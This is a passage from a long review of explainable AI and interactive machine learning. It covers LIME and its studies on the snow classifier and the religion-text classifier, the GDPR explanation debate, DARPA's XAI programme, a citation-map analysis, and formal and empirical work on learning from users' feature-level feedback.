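| "team" | 0.70 |
| "meeting" | 0.60 |
| "baseball" | 0.95 |
| "team" and "meeting" | 0.40 |

Scores of 0.45 for the sender's name, 0.30 for "meeting", 0.20 for "team" and −0.05 for "baseball" reproduce all five probabilities. A real filter would not fit so neatly, so LIME looks for the scores that make the following total as small as possible:

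sum over all variants z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

f(z) is the filter's probability for the variant z, and g(z) is the sum of the scores of the words left in z. The weight π(z) is exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original message and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For pictures, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

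The explanation is local, meaning it describes the filter's behaviour only around one message. A complicated model may behave simply near a single example even if its overall behaviour has no simple summary. If the model isn't simple near that example, no set of scores will fit well. LIME's explanations also cannot include a reason that depends on something other than the features it scores. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as retro, which no list of present and absent patches could explain. On simple models whose important features were known, however, LIME found more than 90% of those features.

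LIME let researchers explain many more kinds of models, but it didn't let them correct those models. The formula is a rough copy of the filter's behaviour and is separate from the filter, so if the office worker changed the score for "team" to zero, the filter would still use its own weight for the word. LIME was also far too slow on some models for rapid rounds of correction like those in Crayons. It took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network.

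### Noticing the snow and deleting the words

Ribeiro and colleagues used the snow classifier to test whether explanations help people see that a model is bad. They first showed ten predictions without explanations to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

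| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change was large, but the sample was small, and no comparison group looked at the pictures again without explanations. Nearly half the students had suspected the background from the start, which suggests that trained people can sometimes infer a shortcut from a few well-chosen examples of a classifier's mistakes. The experiment ended after the students answered, and nobody went on to repair the classifier.

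In a less well-known experiment in the same paper, people repaired a classifier that had to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old collection of online discussions. It was 94.0% accurate on held-back messages from that collection, but only 57.3% accurate on a new set of web pages, where guessing would have given 50%. It had learned from incidental features of the collection. For example, the word "Posting", part of a message header, appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of which were about atheism.

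Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers did not know about the web pages and were not machine learning experts. Each worker saw ten messages, along with the ten words that had most influenced the classifier's prediction for each message, and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted the words each worker had marked and retrained the classifier, so the ten workers in the first round produced ten new classifiers. In the second round, five people worked on each of these, which produced 50 classifiers. A third round produced 250.

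Accuracy on the web pages rose. Each of the three rounds of deletions took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and the workers largely agreed on what to delete. With the better of two ways of choosing messages, the deletions leading to a final classifier averaged 200 words, 174 of them chosen by at least half of the workers. When the researchers themselves removed many of the misleading features by hand, accuracy reached 69.0% on the web pages, while accuracy on the original collection fell to 88.6%. Anyone who judged by the original collection alone would therefore have kept the worse classifier.

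A system that can explain its predictions can use those explanations to choose which messages to ask people about. Ribeiro and colleagues selected messages whose explanations together covered as many of the influential words as possible with little repetition, whereas uncertainty sampling would have picked the messages the classifier was least sure about. A worker could therefore notice a word such as "Posting" even if the classifier was confident about every message that contained it. Classifiers improved more with this rule than with randomly chosen messages.

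A year before DARPA's teams began work, the experiment showed that people without technical training could improve a model through its explanations. It did not show that this works better than labelling, because no group of workers spent the same eleven minutes correcting labels. The task also suited the method, because almost anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and the workers only had to delete words. The office worker would also need to add "baseball".

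Ribeiro and colleagues presented this result as one of several uses of explanations. Their paper's title and opening argument are about trust, which a reader can give or withhold without changing the model. They recognised that EluciDebug shared many of their goals, but distinguished it from LIME because its model was already easy to interpret. DARPA had called EluciDebug basic for much the same reason. Researchers who judged the earlier work by how hard its model was to interpret had little reason to notice that it also let users correct the model.

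### The right to an explanation

Public pressure for accountability gave people another reason to want explanations, again of decisions that somebody else's system had already made. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in April 2016, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan, and requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

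Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the regulation would in effect create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed. They read the binding articles as requiring a general account of how the system works, not the reasons for one person's result. The regulation explicitly mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice took a broader view, ruling in a case about an Austrian credit check that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data.

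On either reading, the explanation is for someone like the loan applicant, who did not train the bank's model and wants to know whether to challenge its decision. She is more than a passive reader, because the regulation lets her give her point of view and contest the result. But if she succeeds, the bank changes its decision about her loan and may leave the model unchanged. Banks also have an obvious reason not to let rejected applicants edit their credit models.

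It is hard to say how strongly the law shaped the research. *Asking Why in AI* links the renewed interest in explanation particularly to concerns about transparency and accountability. Gunning's 2017 update includes a press headline about DARPA's "mission to make an accountable AI". But the law seems to matter less in daily work. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Only three (8.8%) gave compliance with regulations as a goal, while 52.9% named debugging.

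Explainable AI did have a place for people who correct models, since debugging should end with a better model, but those people were mostly developers. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, DARPA's Matt Turek, who took over the programme from Gunning, distinguished three groups: developers use explanations to modify and refine a system, end users use them to make and justify decisions, and regulators use them to check that decisions meet the rules. The office worker does not fit this scheme, because she is her filter's end user and also the only person likely to refine it.

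### Explanations that researchers built for themselves

Some researchers objected early on that the field was not serving end users well either. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the people who would use them. They borrowed the point from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed hard-to-use software on programmers designing it for people like themselves. In a talk abstract in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), Tim Miller urged researchers to draw on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and to focus their evaluation of explanations more on people than on technology.

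Miller's criticism may also help explain why explainable AI gave users no way to correct the model. A researcher who sees that a classifier relies on snow can collect new pictures or change the training code, so she needs only the diagnosis. If she designs explanations with herself in mind, she may not notice that other users can't do either.

Several groups have since counted how often researchers test explanations on people. Miller and colleagues looked at 23 papers from a 2017 workshop and found no such tests. Meike Nauta and colleagues later reviewed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that about one in five included a user evaluation. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database of published papers and preprints with a librarian's help and reported the lowest recent figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

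| Count | Papers | How the researchers looked for tests | Share tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 | A brief scan of one workshop | None |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 | A systematic review | About 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | Keywords in titles and abstracts, then reading | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | A language model answered set questions about each paper | 11% |

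The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human experiment", "user evaluation" or "end-user interview", and 128 of these reported a test on people. They did not search for "user study", a very common name for such a test, and a paper may describe one without mentioning it in the abstract. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers on healthcare alone, so 128 seems too few for the whole field. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

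The 11% is a better guide to machine learning research because Moshkovitz and colleagues took their papers from the field's three main conferences in 2023 and 2024. The language model's answers agreed with their own on 88% of a small sample. They left out human-computer interaction conferences, where such studies are more common. Neither figure measures how good the tests were. In many of the papers that Suh and colleagues read, participants only had to say whether they found something explainable, or choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one.

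Research can pay more attention to people without giving them a way to reply. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) proposes designing explanations around theories of how people learn, shifting attention from the explanation to the person receiving it, but the person is still the one who learns. As late as 2025, *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues) presented the reverse, in which people explain their judgements to an AI system, as a question for a workshop.

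### What DARPA learned

By the time the programme ended in 2021, its researchers had run studies with about 12,700 participants, so DARPA's teams tested their work on people much more than was usual. Turek reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI system was wrong, which is also when a user has something to correct.

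One result came close to the aim DARPA had marked as extra credit. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built a self-driving system that accepted written rules as advice from people. Turek reported that the advice made the driving safer, and that being able to give it raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. He described such "advisable" systems as the counterpart of explainable ones, since they take in explanations and change their behaviour. The result comes from one team and one setting, and greater trust does not by itself show that a model is better.

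In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) expected users to prefer systems whose behaviour they could quickly correct, much as people give one another feedback. They thought systems that could both give and take in explanations would be key to closer collaboration with users. They also found that the most effective research teams combined computer science with human-computer interaction or experimental psychology, but that researchers tended to stay within one discipline and often needed a push to work across several.

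Five years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that most explanation methods still do not specify who may change what in response to an explanation, or within what limits. For instance, a developer may be free to alter the training data, while a doctor who knows that a model is unsafe has no authority to retrain it. Moshkovitz and colleagues want future methods to specify this in advance. They cite Crayons and EluciDebug as earlier feedback loops, but consider them too simple for the feedback that explainable AI now has to handle.

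## How far apart were the two fields, and what kept them apart?

The claim that explainable AI and interactive machine learning grew apart rests mostly on the impressions of people who work in the area. The closest thing to a measurement is a citation study, *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018), which mapped research on explanations from the expert systems of the 1970s to deep learning. Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues work in human-computer interaction and wanted to find out where their field could contribute.

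### How the citation map works

Abdul and colleagues chose 104 papers from their own knowledge and found another 261 by searching the Scopus database for keywords such as "intelligible", "black box" and "explainable". After removing papers they considered irrelevant, they had 289 core papers. They then used Google Scholar to collect 12,412 papers that cited these.

A layout program drew each paper as a dot and placed two core papers closer together the more often later papers cited both. If many later papers cited both TEIRESIAS and LIME, the two would lie close together, even if LIME's own paper never mentioned TEIRESIAS. Abdul and colleagues marked out 28 clusters by eye and grouped them into nine communities. To check this, they ran an algorithm that divides a network into clusters by searching for a high value of a score called modularity. It found 33 clusters, with a modularity of 0.707.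 The five extra clusters were subdivisions of the original 28.

Modularity measures how many more links fall inside clusters than chance would put there:

Q = sum over all clusters of (e − a²)

Here e is the share of all links that join two papers in a given cluster, and a is the share of all link ends in that cluster. If links ignored the clusters, the chance that both ends of a link fell in that cluster would be a × a. Suppose a network has 100 links and two clusters, with 45 links inside each and 10 between them. For each cluster, e is 0.45 and a is 0.5, so Q is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. A score of 0 means the division is no better than chance, and the maximum is 1. Newman and Girvan, who defined the measure in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, put the usual range for networks with real communities at about 0.3 to 0.7.

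The high score of 0.707 is weaker evidence of separate communities than it seems. Bagrow (2012) showed in *Communities and bottlenecks* that trees, which are networks without loops, can score very high even though they contain no densely linked groups. One regular tree with only 53 points scores about 0.7. A network that grows out of 289 core papers probably contains many tree-like branches, because a later paper that cites only one core paper may have just that single link. The case for separate communities depends more on which papers ended up near each other than on the score.

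### Two kinds of explanation research

Explanatory debugging ended up among intelligent user interfaces, close to recommender systems and software agents. This area grew out of expert systems, and its researchers borrowed freely from one another. For example, letting users ask a program "why" began in tools for software engineers and spread to smart homes and other systems that respond to their surroundings.

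On Abdul and colleagues' map, recent work on interpretable machine learning has few connections to work on explaining expert systems. Methods from the mid-2000s for explaining classifiers are closer to that older work. Abdul and colleagues suggest that the newer researchers may be using different techniques, working on different problems or neglecting earlier research, but the map cannot show which.

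The researchers also compared what the papers were about. A program sorted the words of the abstracts into topics, which they then labelled. They could obtain abstracts for only 6,597 of the citing papers, about half.

| | Intelligent and ambient systems | Interpretable machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Whether users can trust and use a system | Methods for making models interpretable |
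| Typical applications | Recommenders, games, smart homes | Medicine and finance |
| Usual test | Real users and situations | Commonly available data sets |

Abdul and colleagues inferred the difference in testing from the topics rather than by counting studies, and they say only that it "appears" to hold. Other groups later counted user studies, and their results suggest the same difference.

### What the map leaves out

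All the core papers are about explanation, so the map does not cover interactive machine learning as a whole. A paper on active learning could appear only if it cited a core paper. The abbreviation "iML" on the map stands for interpretable machine learning. Abdul and colleagues mention interactive machine learning mainly as a possible source of ideas for designers of explanations.

They also removed papers on explanation-based learning because they judged that these were not about explaining or understanding systems. That is true of most of that work, but removing it leaves out one of the early links between explanations and learning. They acknowledge that they had not yet analysed relevance feedback, in which people improve a search by marking which results are useful, or personalisation in information retrieval. They also went back and added core papers when a topic they expected was missing,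 so the communities partly reflect what they expected to find.

The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Teso and colleagues make. It shows a gap within explanation research, between people who explained recent machine learning models and people who designed explanations for users. Explanatory debugging belonged to the second group's work, so someone who entered the field through interpretable machine learning around 2016 could easily have missed it.

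### Has the gap narrowed?

Nobody appears to have repeated the map with core papers from both fields, and later studies also begin with papers on explanation. Rong and colleagues, in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), traced which fields user studies of explanations draw on and which fields cite them. Jacovi, in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), found that research on explanation had its largest bursts of growth outside computer science in 2016, 2018 and 2021. He also found that citation habits differ significantly between fields, so those habits may partly explain why there are few citations between two fields.

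*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin et al., 2018) listed all nine communities on the map but limited its own review to interpretable machine learning, with a focus on deep learning. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) still described three distinct strands of research relevant to interactive explanations: interactive AI as seen from human-computer interaction, tools that let users browse several explanations, and theories of explanation as a dialogue. But this article on explanation appeared in a journal issue about interactive machine learning, a sign of contact between the two fields.

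Explainable AI has paid more attention to users. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey that found 220 user studies of explanations from 2012 to 2022. According to Suh and colleagues, Miller and colleagues' 2017 criticism of the field gained roughly 15 citations in 2018–2019 and 100 in 2023–2024. Some of that rise must come from the growth of the field. Some papers also cited the criticism without acting on it. Five of the 11 citing papers in Suh and colleagues' sample did not test their explanations on people.

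Fewer researchers have taken the further step of letting users correct a model. Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction*, searched for work on explanation interfaces at human-computer interaction venues up to December 2020. They sorted 68 papers by kind of interaction and put nine of them (13%) under "control", where the aim is to bring the model's behaviour to a desired state. They explicitly link this category to interactive machine learning. Some of these nine still did not combine explanation and correction in one program. The tools for AI experts typically showed what was wrong, and the experts had to change the model elsewhere. The search terms included "XAI" and "explanation interface", so the search could have missed papers on correction that used other words.

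Teso and colleagues searched for methods that combine the two fields and listed 22. They call explanatory debugging the first framework to use explanations explicitly in interactive machine learning, and most of the other methods on the list came later. There is now a recognisable area of research between the two fields, but it is harder to tell whether this work has changed either of them. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) still describes most explainable AI as relying on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and says that human-computer interaction researchers have only recently begun to address this. CHI, the main human-computer interaction conference, hosted a workshop on human-centred explainable AI in 2026, where Beretta and Rinzivillo's *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) drew on the psychology of how people look for information.

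### Recommenders that take advice

The best argument against a split between the two fields comes from areas that researchers in both usually consider outside their own field. In a critiquing recommender, users respond to a suggestion by saying what should be different about it, as when MovieLens users asked for a similar film with less violence. Unlike a low rating, a critique gives the system a reason.

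Some recommenders also explained their suggestions. Chromik and Butz describe a music recommender, built by Bostandjiev and colleagues, that shows how it arrived at its suggestions and lets users adjust the weights behind them. In PeerChooser, a film recommender, users drag genres closer to or further from a figure that represents them. Researchers in this area called the combination "scrutability", which means letting users question a system and correct it, and Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff included it in a list of seven goals for explanations.

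These systems did much of what explanatory debugging does, which shows that the combination was already conceivable and technically possible. Their users have a different goal, however. Chromik and Butz argue that people adjust a recommender mainly to learn about the films or music, or about their own taste, and seldom have a particular state of the model in mind. Someone in the mood for a comedy may move the genre closer tonight and back again tomorrow, whereas the office worker wants her filter to stop misfiling baseball messages permanently.

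### Annotators who highlighted their reasons

The language researchers Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked people who were labelling texts to highlight the passages that supported each label. They called these passages rationales. For the baseball message, the office worker would choose "personal" and highlight the words about Saturday's game.

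Training on the rationales as well as the labels made a classifier significantly better at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Zaidan and colleagues suggested that annotators' time was sometimes better spent giving reasons than labelling more examples. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) then built a statistical model of how a person who knows what matters in a text chooses what to highlight. With this model, the learner could estimate what mattered from the highlights. This improved accuracy for every annotator they tested, so the benefit did not depend on one person's style of highlighting.

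A later result complicates the argument for asking people. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that rationales produced by a program helped just as much as human ones, which surprised the researchers. Much of a film review retells the plot, and apparently a program could find the opinionated passages by itself. It would probably do worse where the data are misleading, and in the wolf pictures it might well highlight the snow as evidence.

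Some machine learning researchers asked annotators for rationales as well as labels, having them highlight the words that supported each label. This was only a partial exception to the split between the two fields, because annotators saw no explanation of the classifier's predictions. They highlighted the same words whether or not the classifier already relied on them, and they could not see when it had learned to rely on the wrong words.

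Researchers also disagree about where the boundary between the fields lies. Wondimu and colleagues treat explainability as a branch of interactive machine learning and list the LIME paper under it. *Recent Research Advances on Interactive Machine Learning* (2018), a survey of work with interactive visualisations, includes 14 papers on "interactive model analysis". *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023) covers only visualisation tools whose designers said how people could use them to change a model. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that hardly anyone combined explanation with correction. The claim that the fields were separate is more accurate for the best-known work on each side, such as LIME and active learning.

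### What kept them apart

Researchers and funders have given several reasons for the separation, and others seem plausible in hindsight. For each, showing that the two fields differed does not establish that the difference kept them apart. In the table, "documented" means people involved said so at the time, "measured" means somebody compared the literature systematically, and "inferred" means the connection is plausible but nobody has tested it.

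| Proposed cause | Evidence that the fields differed | Evidence that this kept them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Different users | Documented by DARPA; measured roughly by Abdul and colleagues | Documented for DARPA's programme, otherwise inferred |
| Small models that retrain quickly against large fixed ones | Documented | Documented for DARPA's programme, otherwise inferred |
| Different tests of success | Measured roughly by Abdul and colleagues | Inferred |
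| Separate conferences | Documented | Inferred |
| Funding | Documented on the explainable AI side | Inferred |
| Cost of human effort | Documented | Documented by Sokol and Flach, for explainable AI |

Two of these causes, funding and large models, came too late to have started the separation. In 2003, long before DARPA funded explainable AI, Crayons did not show users the reasons for its output, and its classifier was only a small decision tree. They may still have prolonged the separation. Abdul and colleagues credit DARPA with driving the surge of interest in explanations, and DARPA directed that interest toward people who receive a finished system. Nobody has compared DARPA's spending on explainable AI with what funders spent on interactive machine learning.

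Model size probably mattered more as neural networks improved. Abdul and colleagues note that human-computer interaction researchers had shown the value of explanations with simple classifiers, and urge them to move on to complex ones. Complex classifiers are difficult to combine with rapid interaction. When Sokol and Flach built an explainer that users could question and adjust, they chose a decision tree, partly because they could guarantee that its explanations were correct. Researchers who wanted to explain the most accurate models of the day had to work with networks that users could not retrain between clicks.

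Recommender systems offer a rough test of the idea that the two fields stayed apart because they had different users. Each person is the only authority on their own taste, and designers of recommenders did combine explanation with control. In DARPA's examples, where someone else is responsible for the system, users received only explanations. This pattern fits the idea, but recommenders also differ in that a bad film suggestion does little harm and people give feedback as they choose what to watch. Either difference could also explain why designers combined the two.

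Conferences and tests of success are hard to separate because each conference expects its own kind of evidence. Abdul and colleagues list workshops on interpretability at machine learning conferences in 2016 and 2017, and separate ones on human-centred machine learning and explainable systems at human-computer interaction venues between 2016 and 2018. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) reviews 19 papers from visualisation and human-computer interaction venues, where Boukhelifa and colleagues expected evaluations to go beyond the algorithm's performance. A researcher combining the two approaches would have needed a competitive model to satisfy one audience and a careful user study to satisfy the other. That would discourage many people, though the separate conferences may be as much a result of the division as a cause.

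Of the possible reasons the two fields stayed apart, the human effort required has the most direct evidence. Sokol and Flach attribute the shortage of interactive explanations partly to the lack of an agreed way to evaluate them and to the time and money that user studies take. Developers of a conversational explanation system also need to build an interface, software to interpret questions and compose answers, and a way to keep track of the exchange, and they have to rebuild most of this for each new use. For researchers who only want to test an idea, Sokol and Flach recommend having a person secretly play the part of the system. They were discussing explanations that users can adjust, not models that users can correct, but a study of correction also needs participants, as well as a model that retrains.

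This accounts for only one side of the separation. Researchers in interactive machine learning were already recruiting participants and building interfaces, so the effort this takes cannot explain why they left explanations out. Sokol and Flach mention a possible reason. In many of these studies, a researcher explained the system to participants in person during an introductory session, so there was less reason to build explanations into it.

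## What is the case for giving feedback through explanations?

The argument for exchanging explanations as well as labels, which Teso and colleagues share with the earlier researchers on explanatory debugging, comes down to three claims:

1. People give useful feedback only if they know what the model has learned.
2. A label does not show which reasons are right.
3. People can state the right reasons, and often volunteer them.

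If all three are true, a system should show people its reasons and let them correct those reasons. But one claim can be true when another is false. The annotators who highlighted passages in film reviews improved a classifier without seeing what it had learned. Someone who knows the right reason may also find it quicker to give ten labels than to explain it.

### Ten labels or one statement

Suppose the office worker's mail filter has 1,024 yes-or-no features, such as whether a message contains "baseball", and exactly one of them determines whether a message is personal. She knows which one it is. An ideal active learner would show her a message that has exactly half of the candidate features. If she files it under "personal", the message has the right feature, and if she files it under "work", it doesn't. Either label rules out half of the candidates, so ten labels are enough, as they were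 for finding the cut-off among 1,000 messages. She could instead give the filter its rule in one statement by saying "baseball".

That statement contains as much information as the ten labels, and she can supply it only because she already knows the answer. The saving also depends on how the system asks. If it asked about each feature in turn, it would need about 512 questions on average, so either she has to volunteer the feature or the system has to be good at guessing which features to suggest.

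Labels also scale well with the number of features. With a million features, an ideal learner needs twenty labels instead of ten, so someone who would rather click than think about words loses little. Labels are less efficient on real mail, because no message contains half of all words. If each word appears in 1% of messages, a message that she files under "work" rules out only about ten of the 1,024 candidates. A personal message would narrow the list to about ten, but if she labels messages at random, she can expect to label a hundred to find one.

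If two features always occur together in the available data, no number of labels can show which one matters. Suppose "baseball" and "Saturday" always appear together in a user's email. Each label she gives then counts equally for both words, but she can settle the matter by naming the right one. The difference has no effect until someone writes to her about a Saturday deadline. The same problem arises if snow appears in every training photo of a wolf and in no others.

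A learner could get around this by making up a message that contains only one of the two words and asking her to file it. But Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) note in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* that people may find such arbitrary questions hard to answer.

### Naming the difference between two examples

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, worked out a formal version of the argument. In their protocol, a learner sorts animals into classes and a teacher corrects it:

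1. A new animal arrives, such as a seahorse.
2. The learner predicts a class and gives an earlier example as its explanation. It predicts "mammal" because the seahorse resembles a horse.
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct class, "fish", and a feature that distinguishes the two animals, "lives in water".

Living in water only has to distinguish a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It doesn't distinguish all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too. *Simultaneous Active Learning of Classifiers & Attributes via Relative Feedback* (Biswas and Parikh, 2013) had already used a similar exchange for photographs. The learner would suggest that a picture showed a forest, and the person could reply that it was too open to be a forest.

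Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the examples fall into m groups, such as land mammals, marine mammals and bony fish. All members of a group have the same label, and a single feature is enough to separate any two groups with different labels. The learner does not know the groups, but the teacher's answers always fit them.

The learner keeps a list of rules, each tied to one example it has seen. If the rule for the horse produces a mistake on the seahorse, the learner adds a condition, so the rule now covers mammals "unless they live in water". If no rule applies and the default answer is wrong, it starts a new rule with the feature the teacher named.

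Every mistake therefore adds one condition to the list. The list never has more than one rule per group, so it has at most m rules. Each rule starts with one condition and gains at most m − 1 more, because each correction permanently excludes a whole group. The learner thus makes at most m² mistakes. With ten groups the limit is 100, whether there are fifty features or infinitely many. The mail filter with a single decisive feature has two groups, so its limit is four.

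*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) shows that explanations can reduce the number of mistakes a learner makes from infinitely many to one. In the paper's example, one of infinitely many features determines the label. If the teacher gives only labels, infinitely many features still fit the data after any finite number of examples, so an opponent who chooses the examples can make the learner wrong every time. With feature feedback, the learner answers "no" until its first mistake. The teacher then names the feature, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

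An opponent rarely chooses the emails a person receives, so the more practical benefit concerns rules that combine features, such as "A and B, or C and D". Learning such rules from labels alone can take an impractical amount of computation, but Dasgupta and colleagues' method learns many of them efficiently, including every rule that a decision tree can express.

Dasgupta and colleagues tried the method on a standard data set of 101 animals, with seven classes and 21 yes-or-no features. In the run they report, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. It first called the sea snake a fish, like the herring, and the teacher replied that it had no fins. It later called the sea snake an amphibian, like the frog, and the teacher replied that it had a tail. The teacher was a program that chose its reply at random from the features that distinguished the two animals.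 They called the experiment illustrative and did not report how a learner given only labels would have done.

A NIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) complained that the method seemed to leave all the work of building the model to the user. That is a reasonable description, since every condition in the final rules comes from the user. After the researchers replied, the reviewer still thought the learner was too passive but agreed that feature feedback was not much harder to give than labels.

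### When the teacher gives a wrong reason

The limit of m² mistakes holds only if the teacher never errs. Suppose the teacher explains that a seahorse differs from a horse because it is small. That is true of the two animals, but the rule for mammals now excludes small animals, such as mice. The original algorithm never removes a condition, so it cannot correct the rule.

*Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) therefore allows for k exceptions, examples on which the teacher may answer arbitrarily. It has in mind animals that defy simple rules, such as the penguin and the platypus. Keeping the original algorithm and putting each exception in its own group may require splitting other groups too. In the worst case, a single group splits into more groups than there are features.

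Their algorithm adds a condition only after the teacher has named the same feature more often than exceptions alone could explain. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) presents a simpler algorithm that adds conditions immediately but deletes any rule that reaches m conditions, because a sound rule never needs that many.

| | Exceptions allowed | Maximum number of mistakes | With 10 groups and 5 exceptions |
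|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and colleagues | None | m² | No guarantee |
| Dasgupta and Sabato | k | (m + k)((k + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2) | 915 |
| Sabato | k | m(m − 1) + mk | 140 |

By Sabato's formula, each exception can add ten mistakes when there are ten groups. Bar Oz and colleagues showed more generally that if the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, it can keep the total to (k + 1)d + k with k exceptions, and that for some tasks no learner can do much better. Each exception may therefore waste about as much feedback as the learner would have needed with a perfect teacher. When a learner receives only labels, each additional wrong label eventually adds only about one mistake.

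In the tasks that Bar Oz and colleagues used to prove this, the teacher's reasons reveal nothing until the learner has d of them. Few human teachers would explain themselves this way, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who collects explanations from careless annotators, because learners draw more from a reason than from a label, so a wrong reason can mislead them more.

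### What people suggest when they are free to choose

Researchers often cite Simone Stumpf's 2007 study of printed email explanations as evidence that people volunteer reasons. *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) describes the study more fully. The 13 participants, students without a computer science background, worked with 122 messages that an Enron employee had sorted into four folders. For each message, they saw the folder an algorithm had chosen and a rule, a list of keywords or a similar message as the explanation.

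Stumpf and colleagues sorted 331 suggestions and criticisms into types:

| Type of suggestion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% | Treat "changes" and "policy" as signs of company news |
| Change how much a word counts | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| Process the text differently | 10% | Recognise web addresses |
| Combine features | 5% | Look for a first and last name together |
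| Use relationships | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other | 16% | Allow "not" in rules |

The participants clearly had plenty of reasons to offer. They were free to choose what kind of feedback to give, but the researchers had asked them to help make the predictions as good as possible. An office worker with a full inbox may offer less feedback.

Stumpf and colleagues judged that the two algorithms in the study could potentially use a little over half of the suggestions. Others required knowledge that the algorithms lacked. For instance, one participant wanted a message filed under company news because the chairman had sent it.

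The participants also made mistakes. They disagreed with the algorithm's choice of folder in 28% of cases, correctly in 22% and wrongly in 6%, judging by where the Enron employee had filed the message. Some of these mistakes must have come from sorting a stranger's mail, and the office worker should do better with her own.

A second experiment tested whether the suggestions made a classifier more accurate. Stumpf and colleagues turned the participants' comments about words into constraints on a new email classifier. It ignored any word a participant had rejected and had to count any word a participant had stressed toward the chosen folder. They compared this classifier with one that used only the participants' corrected labels, testing both on 371 new messages from two of the folders.

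On average, the constraints lowered the classifier's accuracy, by about 5% with suggestions participants made in response to keywords and about 3% with those made in response to similar messages. With the keyword suggestions, only three of the 13 participants got a more accurate classifier than labels alone would have given them. This result concerns one way of using the suggestions, and after another experiment with a different method, Stumpf and colleagues concluded that this kind of interaction was feasible. But it shows that a system can perform worse after using people's reasons, even when those reasons are sensible.

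### How long it takes to judge a word

Teso and colleagues write that a handful of explanations is often worth many labels. Checking this requires knowing how long each takes to give. Raghavan and colleagues timed people as they judged documents and single words for five sorting tasks, such as telling messages about baseball from messages about hockey. On average, people took 14.3 seconds to judge a document and 2.8 seconds to judge a word, about a fifth as long.

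People were fairly good at picking out useful words. Raghavan and colleagues ranked the words by how informative they were in the full set of labelled documents. For each task, people found 65% of the top twenty words on average, while a classifier that had seen 50 labelled documents found 38%. Even one participant who often confused news about company earnings with news about acquisitions, and who labelled documents poorly, recognised 14 of the 20 most useful words, perhaps because she only had to decide whether a word would help to tell the documents apart.

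The researchers then simulated a system that asked for both kinds of feedback. In each round, active learning chose a document for the person to label, and the system also suggested ten words. The person marked the relevant words, which then counted ten times as much as the rest. Raghavan and colleagues had collected these judgements beforehand from two or three people per task and replayed them in the simulation. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to a perfect 1 and combines the share of a category's documents that the classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

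| Task | 7 labels | 7 labels and words | 22 labels | 22 labels and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
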